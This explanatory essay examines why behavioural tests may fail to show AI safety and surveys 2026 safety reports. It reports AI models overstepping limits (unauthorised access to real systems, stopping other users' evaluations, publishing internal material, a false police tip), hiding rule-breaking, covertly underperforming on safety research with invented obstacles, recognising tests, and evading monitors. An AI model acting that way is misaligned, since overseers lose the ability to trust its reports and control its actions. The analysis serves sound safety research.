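Engineers trust a load test on a bridge because they know why the bridge held. The stress in the steel depends on the load and the shape of the bridge, not on whether an inspector is present. Some bridges hold for years and then fail, because steel rusts and repeated loads crack it. Engineers know how this happens, so they take it seriously and have bridges inspected for rust and cracks. They ignore the possibility that every bridge will fall at midnight on a particular day, because they know of nothing that could cause it.

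*Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) argues that in machine learning, past observations may not predict what happens in a new situation, and that AI needs good explanations as well as good predictions.

By this standard, most of Arvan's alternatives are easy to dismiss. A rule with a date built into it is more complicated than truthfulness, and training doesn't reward the addition. A network that receives no information about the date couldn't follow such a rule anyway. But the rule "behave well whenever people might be checking" needs no arbitrary date. Training rewards it just as much as real honesty, and a system with its own goals would have a reason to follow it. The worry is therefore that tests could mislead in this specific way, and general doubt about induction doesn't strengthen it.

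### Systems that can recognise a test

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, compares AI with cars. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of what would happen in a real one, and driving on a quiet road will probably reveal a faulty steering wheel before anyone takes the car into traffic. If testing misses a problem, a handful of accidents leads to a recall.

Even cars can behave differently under test, though. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. The essay tentatively suggests that regulators could detect this because they could test cars on the road and understand the device that produced the false readings. Neither may be possible with an advanced AI system. Nobody should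 give one a real opportunity to overpower people just to see what it does, and its inner workings may be too hard to understand.

A second problem is that training against bad behaviour may make it harder to detect. If developers catch a model deceiving them less often after they change its training, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deception or at judging when it would get caught. The essay compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while rivals failed drug tests, but turned out to have run a sophisticated doping programme.

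*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. A test observes a finite set of interactions. Suppose two systems behave identically in all of them but differently elsewhere, perhaps because they can observe something correlated with being tested. Then any test result is as likely from one as from the other, and no analysis of the results can tell them apart. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that such a pair exists. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, and accepts that tests can find specific failures and measure how well a system withstands known kinds of attack.

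The theorem goes beyond the general problem of induction by showing that more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that has to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around the bridge. The agent takes the safe path when it sees nearly complete guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut through the lava. It would also pass a million more tests with guardrails. The agent doesn't need a concept of a test to behave this way, since any observable difference between tests and real use is enough.

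The same paper also shows how developers could reduce the problem. If a system can't tell tests from use, it can't treat them differently. With tests and use equally likely, the bound is

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z;R)).

V is the most that the probability of any kind of response can differ between tests and real use. I(Z;R) is the information that the system's observations Z carry about R, whether it is in a test or in use. If the observations carry 0.005 bits, no response can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. That limit would help testers expose a system that misbehaves often, but it does little to rule out rare disasters. To limit the difference to one in a million by this formula, developers would have to reduce the information to half a trillionth of a bit.

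Developers can move in this direction by taking test cases from real use and auditing real work at random. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* adds that a system that behaves well only when it might get caught could still be useful, if audits are common enough. But a real chance to escape human control would probably look different from anything in a test, and audits would not deter a system that recognised it, because none would follow its escape.

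### Does more capability demand more exact prediction?

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay posted online, argues that tests and other evidence have to meet a higher standard as systems improve. To know whether a system is aligned, people have to predict either its actions or its goals. The essay claims that people cannot predict the actions of a system sufficiently smarter than they are, but this rules out only complete prediction. They can still predict some things about its actions, just as they can be sure that the chess program's next move will be legal.

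The essay's argument about goals is stronger. The goals a system learns will usually differ somewhat from what people want. A weak optimiser may never pursue its goals far enough for the difference to matter, but a strong one will, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes. People therefore need to predict a more capable system's goals more accurately.

How much less depends on the kind of error. In the earlier example of 12 units split among three goods, an objective that left out the third good led a strong optimiser to disaster. If the objective instead includes the third good but gives it half its true importance, the best split by that objective is 4.8, 4.8, 2.4. Its true value is 4.01, only slightly below the maximum of 4.16, and a stronger optimiser would do no further damage. If the objective gives the third good 1% of its true importance, the split becomes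 5.97, 5.97, 0.06 and the true value falls to 0.76. In this example, we need to be more certain that a more capable system's objective leaves out nothing vital, but the weights can still be approximate.

The essay also expresses doubt that tests will keep working, since a capable enough system may be able to get around them. Some AI companies plan to solve safety problems as they arise, with help from future AI systems. The essay acknowledges that nobody knows whether this work will progress faster than the problems get harder.

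### Three million tests for one in a million

Suppose that a system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test, and that it fails independently on each task with probability p. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, because e^−3 is about 0.05. So after n tasks without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

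*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors and surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen doesn't happen. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 1%. The approximation works when the number of cases is more than 30.

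To show that an AI system fails less than once in a million tasks, developers need three million tasks without a failure. If one task does fail, they need about 4.7 million in total. This much testing is more practical for software than for surgeons, because developers can run many copies at once. If each task takes a minute, a thousand copies can complete three million in a little over two days. Testing becomes impractical for much lower failure rates, as with aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. These figures also assume that graders notice every failure. If they miss half, developers who see no failures in n tasks can conclude only that the failure rate is below 6/n, instead of 3/n.

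The rule gives a pessimistic limit, and the true rate is probably lower. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such limits. Suppose two safeguards have each worked in all of 3,000 trials. Each has a failure limit of one in 1,000, which suggests a limit of one in a million for both failing together. This is too pessimistic if the safeguards are independent, because the rate would be that high only if both were as bad as the evidence allows, but it could be far too optimistic if they share a blind spot.

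### When the conditions of use keep widening

The rule of three also requires that the test tasks be a random sample from the conditions of use. The lava-grid agent's tests don't come close to meeting this requirement. After 1,000 test layouts without a failure, the rule puts the agent's failure rate below 0.3%. But in real use, guardrails are present only half the time, so the agent takes the shortcut through the lava in about half the layouts.

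Random sampling becomes harder as a system's operating domain, the conditions in which people let it run, becomes wider. The developers of a machine that sorts letters in one depot can record a month of real letters and test on those. A general assistant receives requests in hundreds of languages and professions, and users will invent new ones after its release. Suppose that its tests represent 99% of its use perfectly and leave out the other 1%. However many tests it passes, it could still fail every time in that 1%, so the tests can't show that its overall failure rate is below 1%. To claim one failure in a million from tests alone, developers would have to leave out less than a millionth of its use.

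Use can also shift towards situations that were rare in the tests. Suppose a system fails only on requests to move money between countries, and on 1% of those. If such requests make up one in 10,000 tests, the measured failure rate is one in a million. If a bank then adopts the system and these requests make up one in 100 tasks, the failure rate rises to one in 10,000, although the system hasn't changed.

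Releasing a system gradually deals with much of this, because early use is a sample of real conditions. Developers can start with a few users, count failures and widen access as the record grows. But this works only if they can survive the failures it reveals. *AGI Ruin* and *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* both argue that some aspects of an AI system's design will have to work on the first high-stakes attempt. No system has yet been tried with a real opportunity to take power from humanity, so the rule of three gives no limit on the chance of failure. Developers can observe how systems behave when they control something small, such as a warehouse. Whether good behavior there is evidence about larger opportunities depends on why the system behaved well, as with the bridge.

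### Is any risk too much?

No number of tests brings the limit to zero. Yampolskiy thinks only zero is acceptable. He writes that where humanity's existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

If this means that any chance of extinction is unacceptable, it rules out too much. Humanity also faces risks from pandemics and asteroids, so not building advanced AI carries some risk too. Suppose an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but would prevent a pandemic that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. By Yampolskiy's standard the system would be unacceptable, although people would be much safer with it. By the same standard, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone is no more acceptable than one with an even chance. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't separate the two systems either, since both expected losses would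 then be infinite.

The claim is more plausible for repeated risks. Großmann gives three reasons why a very low failure rate might not be enough. The first is repetition. If a system is used a billion times and fails once in every million uses on average, it will fail about 1,000 times. Most of these failures may be minor, such as bad restaurant recommendations. But if one failure in 1,000 is catastrophic, one catastrophe is expected, and the chance of at least one is about 63%, assuming that failures are independent. However, copies of the same model are likely to fail on the same inputs, so their failures may cluster, which makes both long periods without failures and many failures at once more likely.

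Großmann's second reason is that one failure can cause others, for instance if a system copies itself. Suppose each failure leads on average to r further failures. If r is below 1, each original failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures in total, counting itself, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit. Developers therefore don't have to prevent every failure as long as they stop failures from spreading. The value of r stays low if a system can't copy itself or write to other systems.

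His third reason is that systems change. Competition may favour systems that last longer or perform better, even if they become less aligned. The failure rate could then rise above the one measured at release. Repeated measurement can catch a gradual rise, but this helps only if people are willing to withdraw a profitable system.

### Adding up the years

Whether small yearly risks make disaster certain depends on how they change over time. If p_t is the risk of disaster in year t, given that none has happened before, the chance of avoiding disaster in every year is (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)(1 − p_3) and so on. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of disaster within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of disaster is at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which is 2%, however many years pass.

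| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Total after 10 years | After 100 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter of 1% and so on | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 6.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

As long as disaster isn't certain in any single year, it is certain eventually only if the yearly risks add up to infinity. This can happen even when the risk keeps falling, as the second row shows. But eventual certainty may matter little in practice. On that row's pattern, the chance of a disaster having happened would still be only about 13% after a million years.

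So the important question is whether people can make systems safer faster than growing capability makes them more dangerous. Suppose that each year use doubles and the share of failures that are catastrophic rises by half. The failure rate then has to fall to a third of its previous level each year to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe constant, and to a sixth to halve that risk.

Risk could fall quickly, because developers can apply a discovery about how to build safer systems to every later system. But human error or malice could keep it from falling below some level. If that level is 1% a year, disaster within a few centuries is very likely. If it is one in a million a year, the remaining risk adds up to only about 0.01% per century. Neither Yampolskiy nor Großmann shows which case applies to AI.

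### A climb to Armageddon

One argument goes further and concludes that safety measures can make disaster worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her get higher first. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up would kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

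They argue that AI safety may be like this:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting anything directly responsible for 10,000 or more deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

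It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that few people will accept. They say the reasoning doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or to aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose the damage from a failure starts at 1 unit and doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. Without a safety measure, AI fails after three years and does 8 units of damage. With it, any failure comes after six years and does 64. If failure is certain, the measure makes the damage eight times greater. But if the measure also gives a 90% chance that no failure ever happens, the expected damage falls to 6.4. In this example, the measure is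 worth taking if it brings the chance of failure below one in eight.

Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "optimism", the view that safety can improve faster than danger grows. One of their three reasons to doubt it is that every safety mechanism depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as regulators, programmers and off-switches, which limits its reliability. This is a good reason to expect some minimum level of risk, but whether failure comes within decades or after a million years depends on how high that minimum is. Combining independent safeguards can also make the risk far lower than the failure rate of any one of them.

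Their second reason is that near-perfect safety requires precision, while doing damage doesn't. Hitting the innermost tenth of a dartboard's bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. This is convincing if only a small share of the system's possible behaviours are safe, as may be true of a system that runs an economy. It is less convincing for a system that has no means of doing the harm in question, because that system can avoid the harm without behaving precisely.

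The third reason is that when AI strengthens both safety and danger, random fluctuations will sometimes put danger ahead even if the two stay balanced, and this will do more damage the later it happens. Suppose safety starts ten steps ahead, and its lead grows or shrinks by one step each year. If the lead is equally likely to grow or shrink, danger is certain to catch up eventually. But if the lead has a 60% chance of growing each year, the chance that danger ever catches up is (40/60)^10, or about 1.7%. A small but lasting advantage for safety is therefore enough to make the first premise false. Whether safety has such an advantage is the same unanswered question about rates of progress as before.

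The second premise holds only up to a point, just as climbing higher doesn't make a fall worse once the climber is high enough for it to kill her. The philosophers reply that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for instance by torturing people forever. But if a failure would already be about as bad as it can get, postponing it gives people more years of life.

Better protection against damage could also weaken the link between power and harm, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply "mitigation". They answer that it depends on the same fallible people and devices, and that some losses, such as deaths, can't be undone. They also argue that mitigation could do harm by making the time of failure more variable. If damage grows as the square of the time to failure, a failure after five years does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely after one year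 or nine does an average of 41. This argument works if damage keeps accelerating, but nets and emergency plans don't generally make the time of failure more variable. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down.

The third premise is true of some safety work. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research on directing AI systems probably also helps make them more capable. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which would speed up development. But a rule that keeps a system away from certain tasks, or delays a more powerful version until people understand the current one, need not raise the level of power at which AI first fails, and may well lower it.

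The argument is also only about the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Someone can save the village but not the other two. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, yet it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. The philosophers agree that saving the village is right, but reply that AI differs because nobody can be completely sure that an AI Armageddon will happen whatever people do, and because an early disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a later one. The first point is consistent with their premise, which requires only a failure that kills 10,000 people. But it gives people a reason to try to prevent the worst outcome as well as to bring the first failure forward.

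The second point is the best part of their case. People learn from small failures, and a measure that hides them without removing their cause can leave people less prepared for a big one. A filter that blocks a model's strange answers has this effect if developers then give the model more responsibility because it seems reliable. They can avoid this by recording what the filter blocks and investigating each case as a failure.

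Even if every premise were true, someone certain that the climber would fall should tell her to come down rather than give her chalk and watch. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument.

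## What recent AI models show about capability and failure

Developers of large language models now publish safety reports with counts of how often each model misbehaved in tests and in use. We can use these counts to examine which part of expected harm (failure rate, exposure or severity) changes as real systems become more capable.

### The experienced guide

The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes it as the company's best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin". The report also says that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any the company has released.

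Anthropic explains how both can be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and these guides can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. Clients can therefore be in more danger with an experienced guide, despite the extra care.

Anthropic lists three ways in which this happens with AI. First, a more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or badly misunderstands a request, especially if it is as good at breaking into computers as Mythos Preview. This raises severity. Second, a more capable model is useful with less supervision and more powerful tools, which raises exposure and often severity. Third, it tends to do complicated work in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow. This doesn't make errors more frequent, but people catch fewer of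 them before they do damage.

In this comparison, the risk also depends on which climb the clients choose. Someone who hired the experienced guide for the novice's easy climb would be safer than with the novice. Similarly, if people gave a better model the old work under the old supervision, much of the added risk would disappear. Some would remain, because a model that can break into computers may gain access nobody meant to give it.

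### Fewer failures, with worse consequences

The failure rate fell on most of Anthropic's tests. Testers who tried to get Mythos Preview to help with harmful projects succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, and Mythos Preview didn't refuse harmless requests more often. Behaviour related to deception also fell by more than half.

Mythos Preview did worse than earlier models on one test. Outside evaluators gave models a conversation in which the model had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards, and Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Whether this outweighs the improvement elsewhere depends on how often such cases arise. Suppose an old model fails in 2% of ordinary cases and 10% of cases that start badly, while a new one fails in 1% and 20%. The new model fails less often overall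 only if fewer than one case in eleven starts badly.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the model. Its software found attempts to get round a restriction in under 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in under 0.0002%. A completion is a single response, and a long task can take hundreds of them. If each completion had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of including an attempt to get round a restriction, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one. In practice the attempts cluster, and Anthropic found them most often when the model lacked access it needed for its task or when a fault had blocked its work.

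The company recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Nearly all of them, including the worst, involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview. A researcher asked one version to stop a particular evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user, despite a specific warning to be careful. Another version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In a few cases, fewer than one interaction in 100,000, a version seemed to recognise that it had broken a rule and tried to hide this. In one such case, it had obtained an exact answer by a forbidden method and reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate.

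Anthropic is fairly confident that these acts were attempts to finish the user's task by unacceptable means, and that the model had no hidden goal. They look like a mild form of what Russell described, in which a system pursues its objective at the expense of whatever the objective omits. Anthropic says reckless acts were unusually rare but tended to have more dramatic consequences than those of less capable models.

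Exposure also rose, as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview broadly, often with more powerful tools and less human involvement than they had allowed earlier models. Outside the company, only selected partners could use it, because Anthropic considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a successor model in November. Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards, is open to all users and costs less than the version it replaced.

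Nobody has put a figure on the damage from each incident, so nobody can multiply the three quantities to compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's view that the risk rose is therefore a judgment, but a reasonable one, because the risk from a model doing far more work with far more access easily outweighs the benefit of a halved failure rate.

### The check that missed the worst behaviour

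Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, which was a new precaution. A team from several departments ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored everyday use.

Anthropic gives several reasons. The very long sessions in which the incidents occurred were hard to reproduce in automated tests. Only a small group had access, so the model was given less varied work. The short deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviour was also rare, so they would have needed a great many transcripts to see it.

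By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000. The full assessment, which took much longer than a day, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts. Testers can find such a behaviour with fewer interactions if they concentrate on situations that provoke it, but they have to know which situations those are.

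This episode supports both sides. Gradual release worked as its defenders hope. Monitored use exposed the problem while the damage was still small, and Anthropic changed the training in response. It found no clear case of a cover-up by the final version. But staff discovered the risk only after giving the model real access, and the company says it had not known how large the risk was.

### Models that suspect a test

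Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during the main set of behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, it found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this rate is low enough that, together with its other evidence, the company can understand the model's behaviour reasonably well.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. It would be a mistake to read this as a rise from 29% to 43%. The later figure counts transcripts in which internal evidence connects the belief that it is a test with a choice the model made, while the earlier one counts those in which the model merely considered the possibility. The rise from 32% to 43% is better evidence that newer models are more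 aware of tests.

The same post criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes behaviour. A rough limit is easy to calculate under generous assumptions. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaves in 1% of all test transcripts but never in the 43% where it acts on a belief that it is in a test. If those transcripts are otherwise like the rest, it would misbehave in 1% ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8%, of similar cases in real use. The tests would understate the failure rate by less than half, so they would still be useful.

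But the assumptions could easily fail. The instruments may miss some of the model's awareness that it is being tested. A model may also be most suspicious in the most important tests, because an easy chance to do something terrible looks staged. In that case, the tests would give a good estimate of ordinary misbehaviour but almost no information about rare disasters.

Test awareness weakens the evidence about the failure rate, but does not itself change the failure rate, exposure or severity. Difficulty overseeing models also weakens this evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models are becoming harder to oversee.

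### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also uses words to rate one narrow kind of danger from its models. A model with extensive access inside a powerful organisation might tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives an increase of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large effect.

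| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |
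| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first of these ratings, and Anthropic kept almost the same wording in February. In April the company assessed separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Anthropic had seen no sign of dangerous long-term goals in the model and had improved its monitoring. But the model was better at working around restrictions, people used it more autonomously, and the company had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic said this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

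The difference between "low" and "very low" is small. The summary of the June report on Mythos 5 first gave the risk as "low", and Anthropic later corrected it to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, in August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave "low" as the company's considered view.

The higher rating mostly reflects greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another company's test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident in which it deliberately gave Mythos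 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

The incidents don't show that newer models misbehave more often. In the first three, human error let actions that should have affected only a simulation affect real systems. Anthropic blames poor operational security, but also two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had seen both faults before, and they had seemed tolerable in a closed environment but became serious once the environment was open.

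According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not covered these contractor chats for eleven months. Human error of this kind is more dangerous when the model is more capable, even if the model is no more inclined to misbehave.

The August report's case for safety can also weaken as models become more capable, even if their behaviour doesn't get worse. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Much of the rest of the argument depends on this, because a clean record is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden its misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models might have stronger covert capabilities than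 it believes, and that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Two weeks later, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews most of these documents, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from November's Mythos 5.2 remains low. He is less impressed by how Anthropic arrives at its ratings: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this usually leads to good decisions. But ratings made this way are too imprecise to measure how risk grows with capability. A step from "very low" to "low" could mean that the company thinks the risk has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold.

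### Real websites and hidden underperformance

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

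One of these cases is hard to blame on advanced capability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released a year earlier, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Even a weak model could do this because it had access to a live website. Anthropic cut off that access, which reduced exposure without having to improve any model's behavior. This is an easy remedy for tests, but it would remove much of the value of an agent meant to work online.

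In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model failed more often on programming tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research. The model completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. Staff had also seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

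The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it grew during the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI thinks that open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the gap. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish that capability produced the gap, but it does show that a newer model can acquire a kind of failure that its predecessor lacked.

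OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which is understandable because a single task reveals so little. The model fails on 84% of the items even when it presumably tries, so another failure looks normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 16% at the usual level of statistical confidence, researchers need roughly 490 independent items under each description. They also have to suspect that there is a difference. Each failure does little harm, but the total could be serious if developers rely on such models to solve safety problems, because the research would proceed more slowly than they thought.

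### Experiments that vary capability

Successive commercial models differ in training, safeguards and use as well as capability. Researchers can separate the effect of capability from the effects of these other differences by varying capability while keeping the task fixed.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents in four simulated settings: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, managing blood sugar and playing a video game. Each agent learned from a flawed proxy for what the researchers wanted. The researchers varied the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, and measured performance on both the proxy and the true objective.

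More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective. In one traffic task, the aim was short journeys but the proxy was average speed. A small network let its cars merge onto the highway. A larger one learned to hold some cars back so that the rest could drive faster, which raised the average speed but made the average journey longer. In some settings the true score dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold, so the drop could not be foreseen from the steady results of weaker agents.

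This result is the best direct evidence for the pessimists, because only capability changed. It confirms in trained systems what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for an idealised optimiser. But the researchers chose proxies they knew were flawed, and nobody corrected them during training. The agents were also much simpler than language models.

A later experiment with language models gave a more mixed answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models to imitate its scores, optimised a language model against these imitations, and checked the results with the original judge. For one method, in which the system writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the true score followed

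R(d) = d(α − βd).

d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the optimised model has moved from where it started, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, the true score rises to 2 at d = 2, then falls back to zero at d = 4. Quality first improved and then declined as optimisation continued, much as in the example of 12 units split among three goods.

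Models exploited larger proxies less. Surprisingly, the size of the language model being optimised made little difference to how much it exploited the proxy. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between its proxy score and its true score was similar, and its true score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. The damage here came from the amount of optimisation against a fixed proxy. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, so this result is weak evidence about much more capable ones. The findings also suggest that developers can reduce the problem by enlarging the proxy and stopping optimisation early.

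### Hot messes

Another experiment, reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), examined what kind of failure remains as models improve. A system could fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. Alexander Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problem repeatedly and split their error into bias, which stays the same from one run to the next, and variance, which changes. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error.

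Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues applied this to leading models on science questions, programming and safety tests. Failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but they were no more coherent on hard tasks, and in several settings they were less coherent. They conclude that future failures may often resemble industrial accidents, and that the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely.

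This is some comfort to people who fear a system with a steady hidden aim, but it is easy to read too much into it. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as total error falls. If a small model has a bias part of 9 and a variance of 9, and a large model has a bias part of 1 and a variance of 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75% while total error falls from 18 to 4.

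Random errors are also easier to reduce than bias. Averaging ten independent answers from that large model would cut its variance to 0.3 and its total error to 1.3, but it would not reduce the bias. However, averaging can't undo an action such as deleting a database, even if an agent does it in only one run out of ten. Incoherence does most harm in long tasks with irreversible steps, which people increasingly give to capable models.

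Anthropic's incidents were rare and hard to predict, like accidents, but in most of them the model erred in the same direction, towards finishing the task whatever the restrictions. They therefore don't fit neatly into either category. Even without a long-term plan, a model with this tendency could cause great harm if somebody gave it a task with enough at stake.

### Comparing models when the tests keep changing

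Most of these figures come from companies that evaluate their own models. Anthropic wrote most of the tests, ran most of them and decided the ratings. It also used Opus 4.6 to summarise what Mythos Preview had done during training. Companies have an interest in good results, so the problems they admit to are more credible than their assurances that a model is safe.

Outside checks exist but have limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. It judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the company had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR had less information about the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"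 section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's account can check its reasoning more easily than its facts.

The tests also change from model to model. After the incidents with Mythos Preview, Anthropic extended its automated tests to cover similar situations better, so a later model could score worse without behaving worse. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look and how much they disclose. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report mildly encouraging because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all.

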